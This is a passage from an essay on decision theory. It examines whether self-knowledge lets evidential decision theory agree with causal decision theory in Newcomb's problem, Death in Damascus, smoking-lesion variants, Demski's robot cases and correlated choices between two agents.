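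If the outcome can depend on the order in which an agent learns things about herself, the defense needs an account of deliberation as a process in time. Skyrms supplied one in 1982, and Huttegger reconstructs it for Newcomb's problem. The chooser has a credence x that she will take both boxes. She calculates the EDT value of each option and uses it as her best estimate of the option's final value. These estimates are evidence about what she will do, so she adjusts x. The new x is evidence about whether the million is in the box, so she evaluates her options again. In Huttegger's formulation, x rises while two-boxing has the higher value, falls while one-boxing does, and stays the same when the values are equal.

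Everything then depends on the gap between two conditional probabilities, that of the million given that she takes one box and that of the million given that she takes both. Taking one box has the higher EDT value whenever

1,000,000 × gap > 1,000

which means whenever the gap exceeds 0.001. (This is Lewis's threshold of 0.5005, restated as a difference between two probabilities.)

If the gap stays fixed during deliberation, at 0.8 for example, the agent simply becomes increasingly sure that she will take one box. This model leaves out the metatickle, because she learns nothing that would weaken the correlation. Skyrms included the metatickle by assuming that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as she approaches certainty about either act. This assumption matches the views of Eells and Jeffrey, who both pictured the end of deliberation as a state in which the agent is almost certain what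 she will do.

The defense did badly, because the agent can end up almost sure that she will take one box, which CDT says is impermissible. For example, if the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), an arbitrary formula, it is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided and zero at both extremes. The gap is then larger than 0.001 for every x between roughly 0.0003 and 0.9997, and anywhere in that range she drifts toward one box. Once x drops below 0.0003, the gap is too small to outweigh the thousand dollars, so two-boxing looks better and x goes back up. She therefore gets stuck there, about 99.97% sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She reaches two-boxing only if she was almost certain of it from the beginning.

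Eells answered by adding an urgency to act. An agent who wants to decide soon will avoid indecision in the later stages of deliberation, and he argued that she would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that this goes beyond EDT, because urgency shows up in how an agent deliberates and not in the preferences that EDT works with, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger also thinks it unclear why urgency alone would lead the agent to take two boxes instead of one.

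### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for x but changes the assumption about the gap. In Skyrms's model the gap depends on how certain the chooser is of her act, so when x stops changing, the gap stops shrinking. Huttegger sees no reason to link the gap to this certainty, because someone can learn a good deal about her own leanings while she is still undecided. In his model the two conditional probabilities are separate quantities that move toward each other throughout deliberation, regardless of what happens to x, and stay equal once they meet. He calls this the *independence dynamics*.

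Take a chooser who starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and assume for simplicity that the two always add up to one:

| P(million) given one box | P(million) given both | Value of one box | Value of both | She moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 900,000 | 101,000 | one box |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 700,000 | 301,000 | one box |
| 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 500,500 | 500,500 | neither |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | both boxes |

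She starts by leaning toward one box, as a plain EDT agent would. Skyrms's agent stops at the third row, but Huttegger's keeps going because her act is still correlated with the million, so she may still have something to find out. Even if she did pause there, the slightest further narrowing of the gap would tip her toward taking both boxes. Whatever probabilities she starts with, she ends up certain that she will take both, as long as no other influence interferes.

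The even odds in the last row result from the simplifying assumption. If the two probabilities can vary independently, they may meet at any value. In one version Huttegger describes, the chooser ends up certain that she will take both boxes and that the million isn't there. Since two-boxing is dominant, the value at which the probabilities meet affects only how much money she expects to get.

This shows that an evidential deliberator with a metatickle doesn't have to get stuck. Huttegger acknowledges, however, that the model assumes, rather than establishes, that the correlation fades. Deliberation might cycle without producing new information. Or the chooser might believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by reflecting, in which case some of the correlation survives.

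He adds that the correlation need not vanish, only become weak enough for the process to reverse. With the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, though, it must become very weak. If the chooser still thinks, after reflection, that the million is half a percentage point more likely given that she takes one box, that difference is worth 5,000 dollars under EDT, five times what is in the clear box.

Huttegger says that an agent *acts with integrity* if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she regards as correct. He claims only that EDT and CDT agree on Newcomb's problem for agents who see themselves this way, and that they may disagree for others. Frank Ramsey had made a bolder claim, that a person's present choice is never evidence, for her at that moment, about anything in the past. That would remove the correlation with the prediction, but Huttegger doesn't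 rely on it.

Huttegger also thinks that an agent without integrity is in a bad position whichever rule she follows. If she follows CDT, she takes both boxes while believing that something other than her own reasons determines what she does. In his view, she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

### Death in Damascus

Khan tested the model on a problem without a dominant act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the problem in 1978, in the paper that also introduced causal decision theory, according to Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. In Khan's version, a woman named Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he will look for her, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and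 the journey subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Neither staying in Damascus nor fleeing to Aleppo is ratifiable. If she has decided on either city, Death is probably going there and she would be better off in the other.

If Death is right 99% of the time, plain EDT values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so it recommends that Tereza stay. Under CDT, however, whichever option she leans toward makes the other look better. In the philosopher James Joyce's deliberative version of CDT, she settles on a *mixed act*, letting a chance device choose with fixed probabilities. Khan gives the probability of fleeing as 0.474, but with these payoffs and a 99% reliable Death it is about 0.45.

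The case also lends some support to Eells's claim, which he argued for with a different example, that CDT needs a metatickle defense. Suppose Tereza begins with a credence of 0.3 that Death is going to Aleppo. By CDT's calculation, staying has a value of 3 and fleeing a value of 6, so she should flee. But deciding to flee gives her strong evidence that Death is going to Aleppo, which the calculation did not take into account. A causal decision theorist therefore also has to explain which of an agent's changing beliefs about herself should guide her.

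Khan asked whether Huttegger's deliberator would arrive at the mixed act. Write s for Tereza's credence that Death goes to Aleppo if she stays, and f for her credence that he goes there if she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so she is indifferent when

s + f = 0.9

In Newcomb's problem the chooser is indifferent when the *difference* between her two conditional probabilities is 0.001. Self-knowledge shrinks this difference toward zero, so it eventually falls below 0.001, by whatever path. In Damascus her choice depends on the *sum* of the two probabilities, which can rise, fall or stay the same as the difference shrinks.

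So the answer depends on exactly how the metatickle works. Khan considers it most plausible that the two probabilities meet at the average of their starting values, since Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum then stays constant, and the starting values determine what she does. If s starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99, they meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. If f started at 0.85 instead, they would meet at 0.43, where staying is worth 4.3 and fleeing 4.7, so she would flee.

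Other assumptions can give opposite answers from the same starting values. Suppose s again starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99. If s rises to 0.99, staying wins by 9.9 to −0.9, but if f instead falls to 0.01, fleeing wins by 8.9 to 0.1.

Tereza could reach the mixed act by deliberating only if the probabilities avoided the average path and became equal exactly when her credence in fleeing had the right value. Khan regards a reconciliation on those terms as forced. She proves that, among problems with two acts and two states, the difficulty can arise in any that has the payoff structure of Death in Damascus but in none that has Newcomb's.

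Once s and f are equal, CDT and EDT give the same scores at the same credences. The remaining dispute is over which credences Tereza should have. Joyce's deliberator keeps treating her own leaning as evidence about where Death is going, and this pulls her back whenever she becomes too sure of either city. Huttegger's deliberator gradually stops doing so. She can end up certain that she will stay in Damascus while giving a 50% chance that Death will be there, which is strange because Death is right 99% of the time.

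In Newcomb's problem, Huttegger could avoid the equivalent oddity by making an agent who is certain of two-boxing also certain that the million is missing. The same change in the Damascus case would make Tereza sure that Death was coming to Damascus as soon as she was sure of staying, and fleeing would look better again. The independence dynamics seems to remove too much, because a metatickle should only stop her act from giving her evidence beyond what her decision gives her. She has no obvious reason to stop learning from the decision.

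### Agreement between mixed strategies

In the AI Alignment Forum post *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT*, Demski derives agreement between the theories while keeping the link between decision and prediction. He represents a decision problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects in which each variable has a probability given its direct causes, or *parents*. To evaluate an act, CDT cuts the arrows into it, and EDT leaves them in place. The two can therefore differ only if the act has a parent that the agent hasn't observed.

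Demski then adds a variable D for the agent's mixed strategy, meaning the probabilities with which she will perform each act. He makes four assumptions:

- She gives an act more than a minimal probability only if it has the highest expected value, by whichever rule she follows.
- Every act has at least that minimal probability, so that EDT's conditional values are always defined.
- When she evaluates the acts, she already knows which mixed strategy she is going to follow.
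- D is the only parent of her act.

Since she knows D, and anything earlier can influence her act only through D, D screens off the act from all earlier unobserved causes. CDT and EDT then agree on the value of every act, and the same mixed strategies are consistent with both. Demski also gives an approximate version, in which the agent knows her strategy only roughly. Her act can then provide only a little evidence, and the difference between the values the two rules assign shrinks toward zero as her self-knowledge improves.

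Under these conditions both rules recommend taking both boxes from an imperfect predictor and confessing in the prisoner's dilemma. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death can predict Tereza's mixed strategy but not the outcome of her chance device. If she knew she was almost sure to stay, both rules would favor fleeing, and if she knew she was almost sure to flee, both would favor staying. The only consistent strategy is to flee with a probability of about 0.45, and EDT and CDT agents both arrive at it. Khan could get this result from Huttegger's dynamics only by careful tuning.

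The argument depends heavily on the assumption that D is the act's only parent. This assumption excludes van Fraassen's prisoners, whose slips have a common cause, and a lesion that makes people smoke against their own decision. It also excludes a predictor who can foresee the chance device's outcome.

The theorem depends just as much on the agent evaluating acts instead of strategies. If an EDT agent compared strategies, the one-boxing strategy would again be excellent news, and Demski acknowledges that his conclusion would no longer follow. He answers that an agent who already knows her strategy can't sensibly condition on having a different one. That fairly describes an agent who has finished deliberating, but it leaves open how she should evaluate her strategies before she knows which one is hers.

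Demski doesn't present the agreement as a success for EDT, since he would like agents to do better in such problems and thinks they need other tools, such as updateless reasoning. XOR blackmail later made him less optimistic about the argument as a whole. In this puzzle, the arrival of a letter depends on a prediction of how its reader will respond. His framework can't represent the puzzle, and people have an intuitive idea of what causes what in it that an EDT agent couldn't learn by trying out different acts.

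## Whether agents know the causes of their decisions

Each version of the defense so far assumes that the agent knows a good deal about herself, but real people often misjudge what they want and why they do things. How much this damages the defense depends on what the agent has to know. The argument does not require her to know all the causes of her behavior, so it is not enough to object that nobody does.

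### Knowing every cause and knowing enough

The strong premise is that the agent knows every cause of her act. No one does, but the premise would be enough for the tickle defense, because the lesion is one of those causes, and smoking can't give her evidence about a lesion she already knows she has.

The weak premise is that the agent knows some set of facts that screens off her act from the outcome. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the more sophisticated versions of EDT this way. In his example, where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, holding the craving fixed screens off smoking from cancer as well as holding the gene fixed does. A smoker can therefore know nothing about the gene, as long as she notices the craving. Eells asked for no more than this. In a passage that Sobel quotes, he required the decision maker to monitor "the relevant aspects of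 his deliberation", and his example was knowing one's beliefs and desires.

Vassend defends CDT, and he thinks that an evidentialist who holds the right variables fixed is in effect imitating it. The smoker doesn't have to pick out those variables, because EDT uses everything she knows. But her craving must then screen off smoking from the lesion given the rest of her knowledge, and extra knowledge can undo the screening. Suppose she knows about her craving and also knows that she slept badly last night. Either stress or the lesion could explain the bad night, and stress makes people smoke. If she can't tell how stressed she is, smoking is evidence of stress, which would explain the bad night and make the lesion less likely, so smoking is now good news. Finding out how stressed she is would restore the screening, so even the weak premise may require her to know about more than one desire.

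### Lewis's objection

Lewis accepted that the defense might work for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. But he objected in *Causal decision theory* that a decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational, since we can sensibly ask what such a person ought to do and whether her methods will lead her to do it. He argued that she might still face a Newcomb problem if she can't tell quite how strong her beliefs and desires are until she acts, or if something other than her beliefs and desires influences her choice.

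Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* suggests that imperfect self-knowledge is hard to avoid, even for careful reasoners. Lewis was answering the suggestion that an agent who is certain she will do whatever EDT recommends could infer that the million is almost certainly missing and conclude that EDT recommends taking both boxes. He objected that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet sure what she will do, so she must be uncertain about her credences, her utilities or the standards of rationality she will follow. He thought the last was the most plausible in this case.

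This raises some difficulty for the defense, which requires an agent to know the causes of her choice without yet knowing the choice itself. She can do so if she hasn't finished the calculation, since she can know a procedure without knowing its output. But if she is unsure which standards she will follow, she doesn't know one of the causes of her decision.

One way for evidentialists to answer Lewis's main objection is to accept the idealization, as Huttegger does. He is comparing the best versions of the two theories, so he thinks it natural to require a decision maker to use all the information that deliberation could give her. He says this requirement, which he takes from Joyce, is hard for real deliberators to meet, since thinking takes them time and effort. It is a fair way to compare two ideals, but it concedes Lewis's point, because a person who falls short of the ideal still has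 to decide whether to smoke.

A different answer is to let the theory use facts about the agent that she doesn't know herself. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein point out that people are never perfectly reliable about their own credences and utilities. Nobody can tell a credence of 0.523924357 from one of 0.523924358. They show that this ignorance causes trouble for any theory that maximizes expected utility. For example, Jane has a credence of 1/2 in rain, but she is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays 2 dollars if her credence in rain is *not* 1/2 and costs her 1 dollar if it is. Given her uncertainty, the bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so she takes it. But she is bound to lose, because her credence is in fact 1/2.

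Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" decision theories, which evaluate acts by the agent's credences conditional on her actual credences, utilities and available acts, whether or not she knows what these are. Self-confident Jane turns the bet down. In the smoker's case, the proposal has the same effect as the tickle but requires no introspection. If the smoker in fact has the desire, self-confident EDT conditions on it, so her chance of cancer is 0.36 whichever act she considers, and she should smoke.

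This answers Lewis if his complaint is that EDT gives partly rational people the wrong advice. It is less helpful if he wanted advice that such people could recognize and follow, because someone who can't tell whether she wants to smoke can't tell what self-confident EDT recommends. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories have the same problem, since those theories also depend on credences and utilities that the agent may misjudge. But they revise CDT in the same way as EDT, so their argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Their revision also changes EDT's rule, which Eells wanted to keep.

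### When introspection is fallible

Most people have some knowledge of their desires but aren't certain of them. Suppose such a person is in the earlier example, where one person in five has the lesion, smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has a utility of −100. Her sense of whether she wants a cigarette is right 90% of the time. It is wrong equally often whether or not she has the desire, and its errors are unrelated to the lesion or to what she goes on to do.

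She now senses that she wants a cigarette. In the population, 26% have the desire, so 23.4% have it and sense it, while 7.4% lack it but sense it by mistake. Her probability of having the desire is therefore 23.4 / 30.8 ≈ 0.76. If she then smokes, that probability rises to 0.96, and if she abstains, it falls to 0.41. Her chance of cancer is 0.35 if she smokes and 0.19 if she abstains.

| Accuracy of her inner sense | P(desire) before acting | P(cancer) if she smokes | P(cancer) if she abstains | Difference | EDT recommends |
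|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inner sense | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Abstaining |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.16 | Abstaining |
| 96% | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 | Either (roughly a tie) |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 | Smoking |
| 100% | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | Smoking |

An inner sense that is right nine times out of ten removes only about a fifth of the correlation, because it leaves her uncertain enough that she can still learn a lot about her desire from her act. People with the desire smoke eight times as often as people without it, and people without it abstain 4.5 times as often as people with it. Whatever her inner sense indicates, the odds that she has the desire are therefore 8 × 4.5 = 36 times higher if she smokes than if she abstains. If her inner sense is 90% accurate and indicates the desire, those odds are only about 3 to 1 before she acts, and abstaining would bring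 them below even. At 99% accuracy they are about 35 to 1, and she would remain fairly sure of the desire even if she abstained.

If she checked again, two readings at 90% with independent errors would reduce the difference to about 0.04, and EDT would recommend smoking. But the errors may well not be independent, since if she mistakes boredom for craving once, she will probably do so again a minute later.

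At the higher stakes considered earlier, where cancer has a disutility of 1,000, her inner sense would have to be right about 99.7% of the time for EDT to recommend smoking. These figures suggest that Armendt's condition, that the agent be aware enough of herself, can be demanding when the act is strong evidence of the desire and the outcome is terrible.

Neal finds the defense "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people who say the smoker should smoke are reasoning causally and add the tickle afterwards to justify their answer. If the tickle were their reason, we would expect them to become less sure of the answer as the smoker's introspection got worse, and to switch sides near 96%. I know of nobody who reacts that way.

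### Causes that bypass desire

Lewis's other possibility was that something besides beliefs and desires influences the choice. The most awkward candidate is the decision rule. A lesion might change how people reason from their desires without changing the desires.

Ahmed and Eells both considered and dismissed the possibility that a common cause, such as the smoking lesion, affects people's choices by influencing which decision rule they use. Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would make people smoke whether or not they had heard that smoking is a sign of it. EDT and CDT give the same advice to people who haven't heard this, so a lesion that only made people favor one rule over the other wouldn't affect whether they smoke. Eells argues that rational people use the correct rule, so a common cause can't affect which rule they use.

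Neal answers Ahmed by changing the story so that everyone has heard of the correlation. Long ago, everyone wanted to smoke, wanted even more to avoid cancer, and believed (wrongly, at the time) that smoking and cancer were correlated without either causing the other. Some people smoked and others didn't. Researchers later find that the correlation has become real. In a randomized trial, smoking has no effect on cancer, and interviews show no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that a lesion promotes both cancer and a way of deciding that favors smoking. Neal admits that the story is implausible but thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual one.

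He replies to Eells that the argument requires everyone involved to have settled on the right decision theory, and that trying to be rational doesn't guarantee that they have. Many careful people have been wrong about Newcomb's problem for decades, whichever side is right.

Suppose that everyone wants to smoke and that 80% of people with the lesion adopt a rule that favors smoking, compared with 20% of people without it. The other figures stay the same. For someone who doesn't know which rule she will end up following, the chance of cancer is about 0.28 if she smokes and 0.08 if she abstains, so EDT recommends abstaining even though she knows her desires perfectly. These chances are almost the same as those for the earlier smoker who knew nothing about her desires.

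Neal thinks she should smoke. He compares her to someone who notices that the people they consider rational get cancer more often than the people they consider irrational, perhaps because some gene affects both rationality and cancer risk. It would be odd for that person to try to avoid cancer by making decisions they regard as irrational. Neal challenges evidentialists who would abstain in her case to explain why they would smoke when the lesion causes smoking by making people want to smoke.

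An evidentialist could answer that the smoker may know her rule as well as her desires. If she is sure which rule she follows, her act is no further evidence about the lesion, and the weak premise holds after all. This answer works for a committed theorist but less well for someone still wondering what it is rational to do, which was the kind of uncertainty Lewis found most plausible in a deliberator.

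Impulses raise a different problem, because they act after the reasoning is over. Suppose a smoker knows her desires and her decision rule, and is nearly sure she will conclude that she should abstain. Occasionally an impulse makes her light a cigarette anyway. If such impulses are three times as common in people with the lesion, her chance of having it is 0.43 if she smokes and about 0.2 if she abstains. Her chance of cancer is then 0.24 if she smokes and 0.14 if she abstains. That difference is just enough for EDT to recommend abstaining, however rare the impulses are.

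What EDT recommends here depends on what she already expects to do. If she were nearly sure that she would decide to smoke, then smoking would be the normal result of her reasoning and almost no evidence about the lesion, so EDT would recommend smoking. The expectation of smoking and the expectation of abstaining are therefore both self-confirming, and she could be stuck abstaining merely because she began by expecting to.

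The natural reply is that she should regard herself as choosing her conclusion, not her final movement. Her reasoning settles what she concludes, but she can't decide to have an impulse. Since the lesion doesn't affect her conclusion, concluding that she should smoke is no evidence of the lesion, and EDT recommends it whatever she expected at the start. Like evaluating decisions instead of acts in van Fraassen's prisoner case, this reply has the drawback of changing what EDT's rule applies to. The change seems easier to accept here, because under the unrevised rule she would treat a twitch as one of her options. But the reply only deals with causes that act after the conclusion, so it doesn't cover Neal's lesion, which affects the conclusion itself.

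### Whether the correlation can exist among people who use EDT

Another problem with the lesion story is that it assumes people with the lesion smoke more than others. Suppose everyone in some population uses EDT, believes the story, and abstains because they can't detect any tickle. Then nobody smokes, so the correlation they believe in doesn't exist among them. If they find this out, EDT will lead them all to smoke, and there will still be no correlation, because everyone will smoke with or without the lesion. For this reason Demski, in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls the standard problem ill-posed as a test of EDT.

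A critic of EDT can reply that the statistics come from other people, who decide in other ways. But then a smoker who knows that she uses EDT knows that she differs from them, and has a reason not to adopt their cancer rates as her own credences. This helps EDT even if she doesn't know what she desires. The critic could instead attribute the correlation to impulses, since even if everyone in a population concludes in favor of abstaining, the lesion can still occasionally make some of them smoke. That version is consistent, but a defender of EDT can answer it with the reply about choosing one's conclusion.

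The worry also applies to the tickle defense's own examples. In the earlier calculation, 80% of people with the desire smoked and 20% abstained. If they all knew their desire, had the same payoffs and followed EDT, they would all smoke, and the probability of cancer given abstaining would be undefined. So the defense needs people with the same desire to choose differently because of something unconnected with the lesion, such as chance or a difference in circumstances.

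### Robots that don't know what they want

Demski designed a case to avoid the inconsistency. A factory has produced two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. All the robots value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

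| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this, but not which type they are. Each has one module that holds its beliefs and another that uses its utility function to calculate the value of its options. The belief module can't access the utility function or observe the calculation. This blocks the tickle defense, because a robot can learn what it values only from what it does. Demski also assumes that every robot occasionally tries an act at random, so that EDT's conditional probabilities are always defined.

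If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be a sure sign of destruction, and EDT would recommend that they abstain. If they smoked only at random, as the others do, smoking would not be a sign of destruction. A smoke-lover would then score smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so EDT would recommend smoking. The equilibrium lies in between. Smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the random rate, which makes the probability of destruction 0.6 given smoking and 0.5 given abstaining. That difference exactly offsets the 10 that smoking is worth to them. If the random rate is 1%, they smoke 1.5% of the time.

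So nearly all the smoke-lovers give up something they enjoy, and the hunter destroys them anyway. According to CDT, they should smoke. The population is consistent, unlike the one in the standard story, because a slight correlation keeps the robots from smoking more. Making the robots *updateless*, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their present information, does not help either. Demski sees no earlier point, when they knew less, at which they could choose a better policy.

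Demski offers a rationale for CDT that fits Lewis's objection. An ideal agent could condition on every input to its decision, and for such an agent CDT and EDT would agree. Less perfect agents can't do this, and CDT makes up for it by cutting the connections that better self-knowledge would have screened off.

Johannes Treutlein replied with a case in which the same ignorance puts CDT at a disadvantage. In this case, the robots don't care whether they are destroyed. Smoking still gives a smoke-lover 10, but it is followed by an illness worth −100 unless the hunter destroys the robot first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter destroys and −90 to one that he spares. For the other robots, smoking is worth −100 either way. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

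A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, scores smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. One that follows EDT notes that the other type would never have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and the hunter will come. It therefore scores smoking at about 10 and smokes. It is right that the hunter will come, since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover.

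EDT's success here is less secure than it looks. Smoking scores above zero for a smoke-lover only if it is more than 90% sure of its type, given that it smokes. If robots of both types smoke at random, smoke-lovers must smoke more than nine times as often as the others. A population of EDT robots that began by abstaining would have no evidence of such a difference and would go on abstaining.

Another commenter defended CDT's answer by redescribing the case. A magical sword helps good people do heroic things and gives evil people a lifelong itch, and nobody knows whether she is good or evil. If half the population is evil, leaving the sword alone seems sensible, even for someone who is good without knowing it. A human might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword and conclude from this tickle that she is good, but the robots can't have such a feeling.

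The redescription makes CDT's caution look reasonable, and a difference between the two cases supports that view. In Demski's case, a smoke-lover does better by smoking whether or not the hunter destroys it, so EDT gives up a guaranteed gain. In Treutlein's, smoking is better only if the hunter comes, so a robot that is unsure of its type could do worse by smoking.

Treutlein attributes the problem to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other type, but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities to evaluate that possibility. One fix is to use each type's utilities to evaluate the possibility of being that type. In Demski's case, every robot then scores smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining at −50. They all smoke, so smoking is no evidence about type. But even the robots that dislike smoking do it, because no robot acts on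 its own tastes any more.

The self-confident theories of Isaacs and Levinstein remove the inconsistency in the other direction, by conditioning the robot's credences on the utilities it actually has:

| | Smoke-lover in Demski's case | Smoke-lover in Treutlein's case |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Almost always abstains | Smokes, if smoking is a reliable sign of its type |
| CDT | Smokes | Abstains |
| Self-confident EDT or CDT | Smokes | Smokes |

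The last row has the best result in both cases, and the robots that dislike smoking abstain in both. This suggests that the problem comes more from keeping the utility function out of the robot's beliefs than from either decision rule. Standard EDT still gives bad advice to a robot whose beliefs leave out its utility function.

How much this matters depends on how often such ignorance occurs. Demski calls the robots badly designed, but considers them a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. Another commenter tried to find a case with a better design. An agent can attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success is 50%, but the agent can first run a computation, at a loss of 10, that moves the chance to either 1% or 99%. Attempting the mission without the computation is worth −450, and running the computation first is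 worth 34.5. The commenter argued that an EDT agent that normally ran the computation would treat its own attempt as a sign that the result had been 99%, and so would attempt the mission without running the computation.

Demski answered that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't run the computation, so an attempt without it is no evidence of a favorable result. The commenter largely conceded, and came to see the example as showing how badly designed an agent must be before the two theories recommend different actions. The comparison is less reassuring for a human smoker, who can easily know whether she has done a calculation but may have to be 96% reliable in judging whether she has a craving.

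## Which correlations between two agents' choices remain

Another person's choice can take the place of cancer in the smoker's problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each decide whether to cooperate, and neither can affect the other's choice. Alice thinks Bob is more likely to cooperate if she does. Whether the tickle defense removes this correlation depends on why she thinks so.

Two agents' choices could match for three main reasons. Similar backgrounds may have given them similar values, some chance event may be influencing them both, or they may work out what to do by the same reasoning.

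| Source of the correlation | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared background that shapes values | The same upbringing | Knowing her own values, if the background affects her choice only through them |
| Shared chance influences | Hot weather that makes both of them irritable | Noticing the influence, or the mood it produces |
| Shared reasoning | The same method of deciding what to do | Knowing what the reasoning concludes, or what Bob does |

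If Alice knows her own values and decision procedure, the correlation due to background mostly disappears. Chance influences can still connect her choice with Bob's unless she detects them. The correlation due to shared reasoning remains until she reaches her conclusion.

### A shared upbringing

Alice and Bob grew up in the same children's home, which was either generous or harsh. They had no other home to compare it with, so they consider the two equally likely. A generous home makes each child kind with probability 0.8, and a harsh one with probability 0.2. Kind people cooperate 90% of the time and others 10%.

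Start with an Alice who has no idea whether she is kind. For someone from each type of home:

P(cooperates | generous) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(cooperates | harsh) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Each of them cooperates half the time overall, and both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.74² + 0.5 × 0.26² ≈ 0.31. Therefore:

P(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates) ≈ 0.31 / 0.5 ≈ 0.62

P(Bob cooperates | Alice defects) ≈ 0.19 / 0.5 ≈ 0.38

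Now suppose Alice realizes that she is kind. Her credence that the home was generous rises to 0.8, so Bob cooperates with probability 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 ≈ 0.64. This probability is the same whether she cooperates or defects, because kind people cooperate at the same rate whichever home they come from. If she had realized that she was not kind, the probability would have been 0.36, whatever she did.

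The original difference of about 0.23 is the product of two other differences. Cooperating instead of defecting would have raised her credence that she is kind from 0.1 to 0.9, and her being kind raises the probability that Bob cooperates from 0.36 to 0.64. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.29 gives 0.23. Once she knows that she is kind, her choice can't change her credence that she is, so the first factor is zero.

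Finnveden proves in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that learning a piece of evidence leaves the correlation unchanged on average if the agent's choice carries no information about that evidence. For example, learning whether Bob went to a particular school might make Alice think their choices are more or less correlated, but she can't predict which. Evidence about oneself can fail this condition. Alice's choice carries information about her own kindness, because kind people cooperate more, so she can predict that learning whether she is kind will weaken the correlation, whatever the answer.

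### Gum and the number of planets

Evidentialists looking for a case that the tickle defense can't handle have tried common causes much deeper than an upbringing. Suppose some law of physics influences both the number of planets in the universe and whether agents like Alice chew gum. Chewing gum would then seem to be evidence about the number of planets. An EDT agent who wanted more planets might chew gum for that reason, which is absurd.

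The reply is to ask how the law could influence her chewing. Presumably it does so by influencing how her species evolved, and so what she likes and what impulses she has:

law → evolution → values and impulses → chewing gum

Alice already knows that she likes gum. Among agents with her tastes and her way of thinking, those who live under the law should chew no more often than those who don't. Her chewing therefore gives her no further evidence about the law, or about planets. (An impulse that overrode her reasoning might still be evidence about the law, but the evidentialist can give the same answer as for the smoker's impulses.)

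In another version, Alice doesn't know how much weight the law has in the Solomonoff prior, an idealized starting distribution that gives more probability to hypotheses that short computer programs can express. This weight is a mathematical fact that could not have been otherwise. The same reply applies, because this fact too could be connected with her chewing only through values and impulses she knows about.

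This version shows that the tickle defense applies to empirical and mathematical facts alike. When an EDT agent supposes that she performs an act, her credences about both kinds of fact can change. An agent with a single model of the world has no reason to treat them differently, and a designer would have to take extra steps to stop her from updating her credences about the mathematical ones. For either kind, the defense works only if the connection between the fact and her act runs entirely through things she already knows.

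The reply is a claim about what Alice's credences should be, not a proof. It assumes that the law doesn't also affect how she gets from her tastes to a decision, or that she knows about any such effect. This is easy to grant for gum and planets, and it is also plausible if the law makes evolved creatures kinder everywhere. Alice may then infer from her own kindness that creatures on other planets are probably kind, but cooperating gives her no further evidence of this.

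### Why self-knowledge only mostly removes a shared background

In the children's home example, the whole difference of 0.23 disappeared, but only because Alice was certain of her kindness and the home had no other effect on her choice. For nothing to remain in a realistic case, she would have to know:

- what her values are, and how strongly she holds them
- any other effect of her background on her choice, such as an effect on how she reasons from her values
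- any passing influence on her that is also affecting Bob

Nor can she know anything that reconnects her choice with Bob's, as the smoker's bad night reconnected smoking with the lesion.

As with the smoker's craving, some correlation remains if Alice has only a fairly good sense of her own values. When she senses that she is kind and this sense is right 90% of the time, the probability that Bob cooperates is 0.64 if she cooperates and 0.50 if she doesn't. At 99% accuracy, the difference would be only about 0.02.

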